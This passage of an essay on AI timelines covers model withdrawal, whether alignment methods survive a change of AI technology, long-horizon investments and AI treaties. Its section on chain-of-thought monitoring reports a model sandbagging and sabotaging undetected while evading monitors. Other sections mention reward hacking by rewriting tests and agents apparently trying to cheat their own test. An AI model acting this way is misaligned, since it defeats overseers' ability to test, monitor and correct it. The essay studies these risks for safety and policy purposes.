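Someone must also be able to withdraw a system before its developer agrees that it is dangerous. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This internal rule is sensible, but the company can change it.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why regulators need their own authority and the will to use it. After the first crash killed 189 people in October 2018, regulators let the model keep flying. They grounded it worldwide only after a second crash killed 157 people the following March, and it did not return to service in the United States for more than a year and a half.

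Withdrawal works only while someone still controls the system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Although OpenAI quickly closed its accidental GitHub post, other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

Withdrawing an AI system may also become harder over an 18-year wait, as hospitals and power companies come to depend on AI. A regulator will hesitate to switch off a system that a hospital cannot work without. Governments could require essential services to keep an older system or a manual procedure ready, and to practise switching to it every year.

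## Alignment research built around today's language models

A company that releases 36 models before the end of 2044 will learn mostly about the kinds of AI it releases. Alignment researchers face the same limit because most of them now study language models. These models are trained to predict text that people wrote, then trained further to be helpful and good at solving problems. Many safety methods rely on features that other kinds of AI may lack, such as reasoning written out in English. If transformative AI turns out to be a different kind of system, those methods may not work on it.

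The risk that a new technology will replace language models is minor if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, because two years leave little time for that to happen. The risk is much more serious for 2044, partly because a late arrival is itself a reason to expect a change. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that language models will eventually lead to transformative AI, and that otherwise a new technology will. Suppose also that the chance of arrival in the 2040s is 10 per cent if language models lead to it and 40 per cent if a new technology does. If transformative AI then did arrive in the 2040s, the chance that it grew out of language models would be only 27 per cent. These numbers don't apply if governments caused the delay, because a treaty could hold back language models that would otherwise have succeeded.

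### A different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a detailed case for expecting a change. He thinks language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people can do this, he argues, so some learning method in the brain must be capable of it, and he expects researchers to find it eventually. He calls the result "brain-like AGI". In June 2025 he guessed that it was 5 to 25 years away, a range that includes 2044.

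He expects very little warning. He cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and he thinks brain-like AGI could need a thousandth of that. Such a training run would be legal under both compute caps described earlier, although Scher and colleagues' treaty would monitor it. He thinks the new technology could go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less.

His sequel, *Foom & Doom 2*, explains why current safety methods would fail. A language model learns which word came next in a human text and then produces that word in similar situations, so it also picks up human habits, including decent ones. Byrnes illustrates the role of imitation with rough, invented odds of a model producing a difficult mathematical proof: 1 in 10^50 before any training, 1 in 1,000 after learning from text, 1 in 100 after training on human ratings, and 30 per cent after practice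 on problems with checkable answers. He credits imitation with 99 per cent of the ability. Counted in factors of ten, his figures give about 95 per cent, which still supports his point.

A brain-like system would learn how people behave, as a hunter learns about deer, but it would not copy them in this way. Its goals would come from a reward function, the computer code that scores its actions. According to Byrnes, nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make the system care about people. It would also keep learning while it worked, so a safety test in January might reveal little about its abilities in June.

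He sees a similar problem with using a weaker, trusted AI to supervise a stronger one. If the stronger system had spent six months building a company, its supervisor would have to acquire much of that system's knowledge before it could judge even one decision.

All this depends on language models not reaching superintelligence, a premise Byrnes states without defending. Ruthenis, another sceptic, argues that they still seem unable to produce new concepts. On this view, it is telling that they contributed to a result as big as OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes solution before producing even a small conceptual insight. But people disagree about what counts as a new concept, and forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI.

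### The case for gradual change

Most of the field expects more continuity with today's language models. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from 2023 and early 2024, found that many respondents expected the first human-level AI to be a larger language model with some additions.

A comment below Byrnes's first essay gives reasons to expect gradual change even if the technology is new. Someone would probably build a weak version first and combine it with language models. Companies would also try it on huge clusters long before anyone made it efficient enough to run on a gaming computer. The commenter points out that language models took years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern one. Developers could also train a brain-like system partly on human text, which might preserve some of the safety that comes from imitation.

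The commenter has the stronger argument about speed, because companies that already own enormous data centers would have good reason to test a promising method at scale. But today's safety methods might not apply even if change were gradual, because after 18 years of small changes, an AI system descended from today's language models might have very little in common with them.

### What each method depends on

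| Research | What it needs | What would end its usefulness | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | Reasoning in text that people can read | Reasoning that stays inside the network, or a model that controls what it writes | Monitoring of the system's actions |
| Interpreting transformer internals | A network with a known design | A very different design, or a network that never stops changing | General techniques for finding concepts in neural networks |
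| Training that draws on human text | Behaviour learned mainly from people | Abilities learned mainly through trial and reward | Ways to collect and check human judgments |
| Evaluations and threat models | Abilities that stay the same between testing and use | Continual learning after the test | Secure test sites, experienced testers and lists of possible harms |
| General theory | Correct assumptions about how AI learns and chooses | A system that breaks those assumptions | The mathematics, though perhaps with no use for it |

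Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would probably transfer in part to other kinds of AI. In 2024 Anthropic researchers identified millions of features, or patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in one of its Claude models. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge constantly. A different network would need a new analysis, but researchers could try similar techniques. Byrnes still regards brain-like AGI as a form of machine learning, so they would not have to start from nothing. If the network kept changing as it worked, though, they would have to keep repeating the analysis.

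Human text could lose its influence on language models without any new invention. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding success on tasks with checkable answers. Byrnes thinks this makes models more capable but also more willing to lie and cheat, because it rewards whatever works. If such training came to supply most of a model's abilities, methods that gently adjust habits learned from people would have much less to adjust.

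Some parts of a threat model, which describes how AI could cause a disaster, stay relevant longer than others. A list of steps in making a biological weapon stays relevant whatever technology the AI uses, but an estimate of which model could help with those steps does not. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* accepts that language models probably lack the hidden goals that worried earlier theorists, but treats this as evidence that they will not become AGI. The claim in its title is too extreme to guide research, because studying today's models also teaches people how to monitor and test AI.

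The usefulness of much general theory also depends on which technology is developed, even though such theory looks like the safest choice for 2044. Byrnes, for example, studies reward functions for brain-like AGI. The commenter doubts that brain-like AGI is the most likely alternative even if language models fail. If a different kind of AI is developed, some of Byrnes's research could also prove irrelevant.

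### Written reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Safety methods can become obsolete even if the kind of AI stays the same. Many current models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers reward the final answer and do not directly train the steps, so a model that has learned to keep plans to misbehave out of its answers may still write them in the steps. A second AI system can then read the steps, flag the plan and block the action. The steps are an imperfect record of what happens inside the model, but the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) judged that they often correspond to the model's high-level reasoning.

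The 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile". In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, one co-author urged developers to use the opportunity while it lasted.

The ability to monitor models through their chain of thought began to weaken within 14 months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. According to The Stack, the model's safety documentation described the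 decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to hide its behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI may be right that this is a sign of better alignment, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the difference could reflect weaker monitoring.

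Astra's design may also matter. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that part of the model is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same block of the network several times without writing down the intermediate results. Studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable, and Pachocki thought monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to design. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell how much the loops contributed to Astra's results.

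Kokotajlo replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Possible savings of 50 per cent or more would give them a strong commercial reason to do so. Losing chains of thought would be serious, because investigators relied heavily on them to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI concluded that researchers need ways to audit models that do not depend on written reasoning.

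### What happened to the research of 2016–2018

Alignment research has already been through one change of technology. Between 2016 and 2018, many safety researchers imagined advanced AI as an agent that learns by trial and reward, like the programs then mastering Go and Atari games. The transformer appeared in 2017, but language models did not dominate safety research until several years later.

Of the earlier alignment methods, learning from human preferences carried over best to language models. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. A separate network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the robot's reward. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a scoring rule for. OpenAI later used the same approach with pairs of written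 answers. In its 2022 InstructGPT study, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same kind of training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is still useful as a list of questions. It used an imaginary cleaning robot to describe five problems, including unwanted side effects and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Few people now worry about cleaning robots, but a language model that rewrites a programming test so that any code will pass is also reward hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to learn how to cheat on their own test.

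Other work found much less use:

- **Gridworld tests.** In 2017 DeepMind published eight small, chessboard-like worlds for testing agents. One checked whether an agent behaved differently without a supervisor. Language model developers still ask that question, but they need entirely different tests.
- **Impact penalties.** Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 that an agent should lose points for making other situations harder to reach, for example by breaking a vase. This requires a way to compare the situations an agent could reach with those it could have reached otherwise. Nobody has a practical way to do that for a chatbot giving advice.
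- **Logical induction.** In 2016 MIRI researchers showed how a computer could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proved them. No efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount. The method was far too slow for practical use, and language models were built without it.

The earlier alignment work that carried over to language models depended little on how the AI worked. People can compare two videos or two essays, and they can recognise cheating in either a robot or a chatbot. By contrast, gridworlds and impact penalties depended on a simple world with clearly separate states, and logical induction described an ideal reasoner that required too much computation to run in practice.

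The pattern has other explanations. Learning from preferences also made products more useful, so companies had a reason to fund it. Amodei co-wrote both successful papers and later co-founded Anthropic, so he was well placed to carry the ideas forward. Five examples chosen with hindsight are not enough to show which explanation matters most.

Some neglected research could also become useful again. Byrnes thinks the safety problems of brain-like AGI would resemble those of MuZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself to play board games and Atari, more than those of a language model. If he is right, researchers in the 2040s might find the old papers on reward-driven agents more useful than most of today's alignment research. Archiving code and negative results would take very little effort and would make the older work easier to revive.

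### Whether AI could redo the work

Even someone who expects a different technology to replace language models has good reasons to study them. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it will probably be a language model or something close to one, and nobody will have time to start again. Byrnes says he does not want to discourage people from preparing for that possibility. Research on language models also trains researchers and supports institutions that can outlast a particular method.

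A newer argument is that AI could soon redo much of the research on whatever system comes next. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Anthropic's Claude to correct 10 kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. Claude proposed training methods and data, tested the results and tried again. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found fixes for all 10 without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests withheld from Claude and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

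On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. A model that started with 60 points out of 100 would reach 94 with the automated researchers' improvements and 68 with the human researchers'. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that AI agents also outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

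These results are impressive, but Claude was working on problems that public benchmarks already measure, and nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence of unknown design would remain safe. Moving to a model 4.7 times larger is also a much smaller change than moving to a different technology. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI as a whole.

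*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI-generated research could produce confident but wrong safety claims. Training would tend to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice, and agents built from the same model may make the same mistakes. If ten reviewers each miss a flaw 10 per cent of the time, all ten will miss it once in 10 billion cases when their mistakes are independent, but once in ten when they are copies that always fail together.

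Obsolescence would still matter less if AI agents could adapt old methods to a new system in weeks. Byrnes thinks there would be no time to do this, because any brain-like AI able to help with alignment could more easily invent superintelligence. His objection is weaker if language models do the work, since they could start as soon as their users learned how the new system worked. He expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, but Anthropic's results already make that look doubtful for well-defined problems. Researchers today could therefore concentrate on what agents do badly, especially on finding ways to check research that humans struggle to judge.

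### Losing an unusually safe kind of AI

Forethought has suggested that the present kind of AI may be unusually safe, which would make a later switch to another kind risky in itself. One reason, according to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, is that an AI that becomes intelligent mainly by imitating people will probably have roughly human goals. Byrnes largely agrees about current models, although he thinks reward-based training is reducing this advantage.

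*Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much less hopeful that modern training methods can produce a friendly superintelligence. It points out that nobody can explain exactly why current models have behaved in several worrying ways. That is a good reason not to trust language models with great power, but it does not show that an agent trained purely on rewards would be safer.

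Governments should therefore be careful about pushing developers to replace language models. A compute cap could push them that way by making methods that need less compute more attractive. Byrnes worries that campaigns against language models could have a similar effect, because researchers working on alternatives can present themselves as allies. Regulators could reduce the risk by writing rules that cover any general AI system, whatever its technology, and by requiring developers to show that outsiders can monitor a new design before they scale it up. The industry standard on keeping written reasoning readable that Kokotajlo called for in his reply to Pachocki would be a start.

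For researchers, the date of the last major change in technology could matter more than the date advanced AI arrives. They would have 14 years to study a new kind of AI before the end of 2044 if it appeared at the end of 2030, but only two, as in the early case, if it appeared at the end of 2042. Funders can prepare by supporting a few groups now that work on alternatives to language models and by asking other groups to try their methods on a second kind of system. An interpretability tool that works on both a language model and a small game-playing agent is more likely to be useful in 2044 than one tested only on transformers.

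## Investments that take ten years or more to pay off

A funder who pays for research aimed at the 2040s risks transformative AI arriving before the researchers finish. A student starting a doctorate and a junior official hoping to run a department one day take the same risk. One response is to choose only work that produces results within a year or two. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2044, people who did that will have passed up about 16 years in which slower and possibly better work could have produced results.

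### Ord's case for planning across many dates

In "Broad Timelines", published in March 2026, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years away. In July he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that his median was still 2038 and that he could not rule out an arrival within nine months.

Ord's range is so wide partly because well-informed people disagree about the date, and a planner who adopts one camp's view has to assume that everyone else is almost certainly wrong. The range also reflects each forecaster's own uncertainty. In March, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would exist by then. His forecast implied a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35 per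 cent in the next, 13 per cent in the following one, and 24 per cent after that. His group has since moved its dates earlier.

Ord therefore argues that planners should prepare for the whole range of possible arrival dates, and he warns politicians not to treat uncertainty as permission to pick the date they like best. He compares them to the mayor of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor needs an evacuation plan now, but should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, because those take longer.

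Ord's own example is a book. Planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for publication and then waiting another year or more for people to act on it takes about five years. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now often meets people working on those risks who say the book inspired them.

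### The arithmetic of a slow project

The book example generalises to a simple formula. If a project takes *t* years, its expected value is *S*(*t*) × *V*, where *S*(*t*) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived after *t* years and *V* is the project's value if it finishes in time. A ten-year project beats a one-year project when

*V*₁₀ / *V*₁ > *S*(1) / *S*(10).

Ord's forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of arrival within 3 years, 20 per cent within 5 and 50 per cent within 12. Linear interpolation between those points gives a 97 per cent chance that advanced AI will not have arrived after one year, *S*(1), and a 59 per cent chance after ten, *S*(10). The ten-year project is then the better choice if it would be worth more than 1.6 times as much as the one-year project.

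That comparison suits a funder who makes one grant and waits. It makes the slow project look too good for someone who would work on it full time, because that person could complete up to ten one-year projects instead. The last column of the table accounts for this by adding up the chances of finishing each of the ten short projects before transformative AI arrives.

| Forecast | One-year project finishes in time | Ten-year project finishes in time | Payoff needed to beat one short project | Payoff needed to beat ten in a row |
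|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain arrival at the end of 2044 | 100% | 100% | 1 time | 10 times |
| Ord, March 2026 | 97% | 59% | 1.6 times | 13 times |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 90% | 27% | 3.4 times | 19 times |
| A 25% chance every year (invented) | 75% | 6% | 13 times | 50 times |

The risk of early arrival means that a full-time ten-year project must be worth more to justify starting it. With Ord's dates, the required value rises by about a third, from 10 times that of a one-year project to 13 times. With Kokotajlo's dates, it nearly doubles. For anyone certain that AI would arrive at the end of 2028, no payoff would justify starting such a project.

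According to 80,000 Hours' summary of its interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value because AGI could arrive early, and still be the better choice if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. In his essay, Ord more cautiously guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

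The formula assigns no value to an unfinished project, but such projects are often worth something. London's main sewers, begun in 1859 and completed around 1875, saved many lives before they were finished. When cholera returned in 1866, it killed more than 5,000 people in the East End, which the new system did not yet fully serve, but did much less harm in most of the city. Unfinished research might also keep some value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an incomplete research agenda to capable AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgment about what to study.

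### The main candidates

The lead times below are rough, and those for theory and enhancement are little more than guesses.

| Investment | Lead time | Use by the end of 2028 | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new research field | About 10 years | Very little | Good precedents, unknown failure rate |
| Government careers | 2 years for training, 10 to 20 for high office | Some, from junior staff | Well established |
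| Safety research in China | 8 years or more to train new supervisors | Some, from existing researchers | Plausible, but exposed to politics |
| Biosecurity infrastructure | 5 to 15 years | Partial | Well established, whatever happens with AI |
| Basic theory | Often 15 years or more | Almost none | Speculative |
| Human intelligence enhancement | 18 years or more if it starts with embryos | None | Highly speculative |

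Research fields and organisations can grow from almost nothing over a decade or more. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance, and Ord did not know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and several governments want their advice. Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, with 23 members in 2009. It now has more than 10,000. That is growth of about 43 per cent a year, a steady rate that would have produced only 47 members after two years. But both examples are successes that Ord knows well, and counting the fields and charities that never took off would make the average payoff look much lower.

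Government careers are slow but predictable. The average member of the US House of Representatives is about 58, so someone who turns 30 in 2026 would still be about ten years younger than that in 2044. Forethought suggests supporting candidates for state office and junior national posts, who can use those jobs to reach more influential ones. Barack Obama entered the Illinois Senate in 1997 and became president 12 years later, which is exceptionally fast. Funders can't reliably identify future presidents among state legislators, so they would have to support many people, most of whom will never hold high office, though officials are also useful in junior posts.

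Forethought also sees more value in building up AI safety research in China if advanced AI arrives late, because the work takes a long time and China is more likely to matter by then. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* likewise places Chinese domestic policy among the work that is worthwhile on medium and longer timelines. If a student needs five years for a doctorate and three more before supervising others, 18 years is enough for two academic generations. Since 2017 Chinese law has required foreign non-profits to register with the Ministry of Public Security, which limits what foreign funders can do, so Chinese universities and companies would need to lead the work and pay for most of it.

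The case for biosecurity infrastructure depends least on when AI arrives, because a natural pandemic could justify the spending even if AI never made engineered pandemics easier to cause. This infrastructure includes laboratories that monitor sewage for new viruses, systems that clean indoor air, stocks of protective equipment, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a key step towards mRNA vaccines in 2005, 15 years before the first ones reached the public. Equipment wears out, though, and masks bought in 2027 would expire long before 2044.

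Basic theory is a much riskier investment. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their method for agreeing on a secret key over an open line in 1976, and web browsers began to rely on this kind of cryptography in the mid-1990s. A theory of safe AI that took as long to come into use would be ready just in time for 2044. But most theory is never put to such important use, and alignment theory could rest on wrong assumptions about the kind of AI people build. Alignment theory costs little enough that a few small groups are still worth funding.

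Some people hope that more intelligent humans could solve problems that today's researchers can't. The method closest to use is embryo selection, in which parents undergoing IVF choose among embryos by genetic score. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by only about 2.5 points on average. A child born at the end of 2027 would be 17 at the end of 2044, too young to have done much alignment research. Gene editing might have larger effects, but nobody knows how to do it safely for a trait influenced by thousands of genes. Enhancing adults would be faster, but no one has shown that it works.

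Moral objections add to the delay. Ord cites cloning and genetic enhancement as things researchers could do but mostly don't want to, and he wants a similar norm against dangerous AI research. A few American companies already offer embryo scores for intelligence, so the norm against genetic enhancement may be weakening. Even so, enhancement belongs at the bottom of the list for 2044. It might matter more to someone who expects transformative AI in the second half of the century.

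### Forethought's leverage estimates

The formula for slow projects leaves out leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives at a particular date. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill estimate leverage for two kinds of work in Forethought's January 2026 note.

The value of work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Other work, such as preventing a coup that uses AI, improves the future people get if they avoid a takeover. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

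Taylor and MacAskill conclude that work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if advanced AI is 2 to 10 years away. Researchers and officials who can act immediately should focus on the early end of that range, and funders on the later end, since it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in two years. If AI is more than ten years away, Taylor and MacAskill expect a takeover to be less likely, so work on making the future better probably has the most leverage.

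Each author guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them to compare the value of the future at different dates. Each guess assumes that no AI takeover has happened and that things have gone well in the rows above it.

| Chance of (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
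| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Forethought uses these guesses to estimate that the future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if advanced AI arrived in 2035 than if it arrived in 2027, and 55 to 90 per cent more valuable than if it arrived in 2045. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The estimate is lower for 2027 mainly because of the danger that a few people seize power during a fast takeoff, and lower for 2045 mainly because authoritarian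 governments, especially China's, would have more influence.

These numbers are very rough. Taylor and MacAskill call many of them "illegible guesses", and Taylor's totals are about four or five times MacAskill's. Forethought gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 0.14, but her four guesses multiply to 0.16, which would reduce 2035's advantage over 2045 in her estimates from 93 per cent to 75 per cent. If she gave 2045 the same 55 per cent chance of avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining as 2035, 2045 would move from last place to second. Taylor and MacAskill initially expected later dates to look best, and they say the earliest date could easily have come first if they had repeated the exercise on another day. Their distinction between the two kinds of work is more useful than their percentages.

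### The case for concentrating on early arrival

The best reply to Ord came from a commenter on his essay, who accepted that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early dates. The commenter argued that early arrival is riskier, so there is more danger to remove, and that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each person's work makes more difference. Early arrival is also easier to plan for, in the commenter's view, because the companies, leaders and methods will probably be those of today, and people tend to think more clearly about a concrete situation. The commenter also expected work aimed at early dates to stay fairly useful if AI came late, and work aimed at late dates to be less useful if it came early.

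*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post by Trevor Levin, shows how much such arguments can change a decision. Levin imagines someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027. The degree would make their later work 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036 and have no effect after that. Using rough estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Levin places 15 per cent of the important decisions about AI before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–32, 20 per cent in 2033–36 and 40 per cent later.

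Without the degree, this person would be at work for the 60 per cent of important decisions made by the end of 2036. With it, they would miss the first 15 per cent but be 1.4 times as effective for the other 45, so the degree scores higher, at 63. Levin then triples the weight of decisions before 2029 and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third. After the shares are rescaled to total 100, going straight to work scores about 87 and taking the degree about 60.

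The result is sensitive to the multiplier for early decisions. If the other weights stay the same, any multiplier above 1.2 would make the degree a mistake, so someone who thinks Levin's threefold figure is far too high might still agree with the conclusion. But Levin adapted the multipliers from a 2024 survey inside the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The survey asked a slightly different question, and Levin says the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong".

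### What the two sides disagree about

They disagree less about dates than one might expect. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, while Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI, a later milestone, in that time. Using Kokotajlo's forecast instead of Ord's only doubles the payoff a ten-year project needs to beat a single short project, but Levin's multipliers make influence over a decision before 2029 worth nine times as much as the same influence after 2036. It therefore matters more whether those multipliers are roughly right than whether the median is 2031 or 2038, and nobody has found a good way to measure them.

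The two sides also disagree about how useful work planned for one arrival date would be if AI arrived at another. In alignment research, learning from human preferences carried over to language models, but several other methods did not. Some work that assumes an early arrival also does harm if AI comes late. AI companies can use the claim that powerful AI is imminent to justify racing to build it, and the race continues even if the claim is wrong.

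They also disagree about what most needs doing. The counterargument the commenter found most persuasive rests on two claims, that a large share of the work should go into making the future good and that effort spent on this achieves more if AI comes late. The commenter accepted neither claim but was very unsure. Someone who accepts both has a strong reason to plan for AI arriving in the 2040s.

While people prepare for early arrival, anything they can do quickly, such as writing a detailed policy, can wait until it becomes clear that AI is late. Work that has to happen in sequence needs to start now. A funder who waits until 2036 to start a research field or support a junior politician will have 8 years left before the end of 2044 instead of 18, and more money will not shorten the time an official needs to gain experience.

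Dividing the work between people deals with most of this. Ord wants governments and the safety community to make sure someone is preparing for each plausible date, but he does not think every individual needs to prepare for all of them. People who already advise ministers or work inside AI companies should concentrate on the next few years. A 19-year-old undergraduate has much more reason to take the doctorate, because they can do little before the end of 2028 but will be only 37 at the end of 2044.

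## International treaties and AI agencies

An international treaty can also take more than ten years to produce benefits. Writers who expect transformative AI by 2028 often dismiss treaties for this reason, and the history of arms control largely supports their view. With 18 years, governments could finish negotiations and develop inspection tools that do not exist yet. But as countries acquire more compute, they may have less time to respond when one of them cheats.

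### The main proposals

The most familiar proposal is an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need one for superintelligence, to inspect any project above a set level of capability or compute. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke in favour of an IAEA-like body for AI the following month.

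The IAEA checks each country's own records of its nuclear material. Its inspectors measure the material, fit seals and cameras, and take samples. They cannot punish anyone, but the agency's board can report a country to the UN Security Council. An AI agency would count chips instead of uranium. Its job would be harder in one respect, because a thief can copy a trained model, which is impossible with uranium.

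Other writers want a joint laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multilateral AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. CERN is an odd model for this because it publishes its results and cannot stop anyone else from building an accelerator, whereas the consortium would need strict secrecy and inspectors to enforce its monopoly. Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" would only pool money and chips for research. Governments could agree to such a project much more easily, but it would not stop a race to develop advanced AI.

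The third option is an agreement between the United States and China to limit superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) outlines Plan A, the AI Futures Project's version. Under this plan, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

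### Why writers who expect AI soon object

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty fanciful. He argued that a lead of a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement and afraid that the other was about to. Any treaty that takes years to negotiate would also violate thezvi's rule against plans that need more time than 2027 allows. MIRI's researchers also worry that advanced AI will arrive early, but they want a treaty anyway because they expect extinction without one.

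If advanced AI arrived in the 2040s, the complaint that there is too little time to negotiate would no longer apply, but Aschenbrenner's point about breaking the agreement would be just as strong in 2044 if the last stages of development went quickly.

### How long comparable treaties took

The table gives the time from an early public proposal for each agreement to the date it took legal effect. The last column shows when a treaty that governments first proposed at the end of 2026 would take effect at the same pace.

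| Agreement | First proposal | Opened for signature | In force | Total time | Same pace from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3.6 years | Mid-2030 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | April 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 5.7 years | Late 2032 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 years | Spring 2038 |
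| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 29 years | About 2055 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | April 1954 | September 1996 | Not in force | More than 72 years | Unknown |

None of the five would have been in place by the end of 2028, and three would have been by the end of 2044. Some of these results depend on when one starts counting. The IAEA took 11 years counting from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 years counting from the creation of a dedicated working group in 1980, so it would just have been in place by the end of 2044.

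For these treaties, most of the time went on agreeing the text. Once countries could sign, the IAEA Statute took nine months to come into force, the Montreal Protocol a little over 15 months and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 20 months. Governments that already had an agreed text could therefore have a treaty in force by the end of 2028, if they wanted one badly enough. So drafting a treaty in advance is worthwhile even for people who expect advanced AI soon, and it costs almost nothing.

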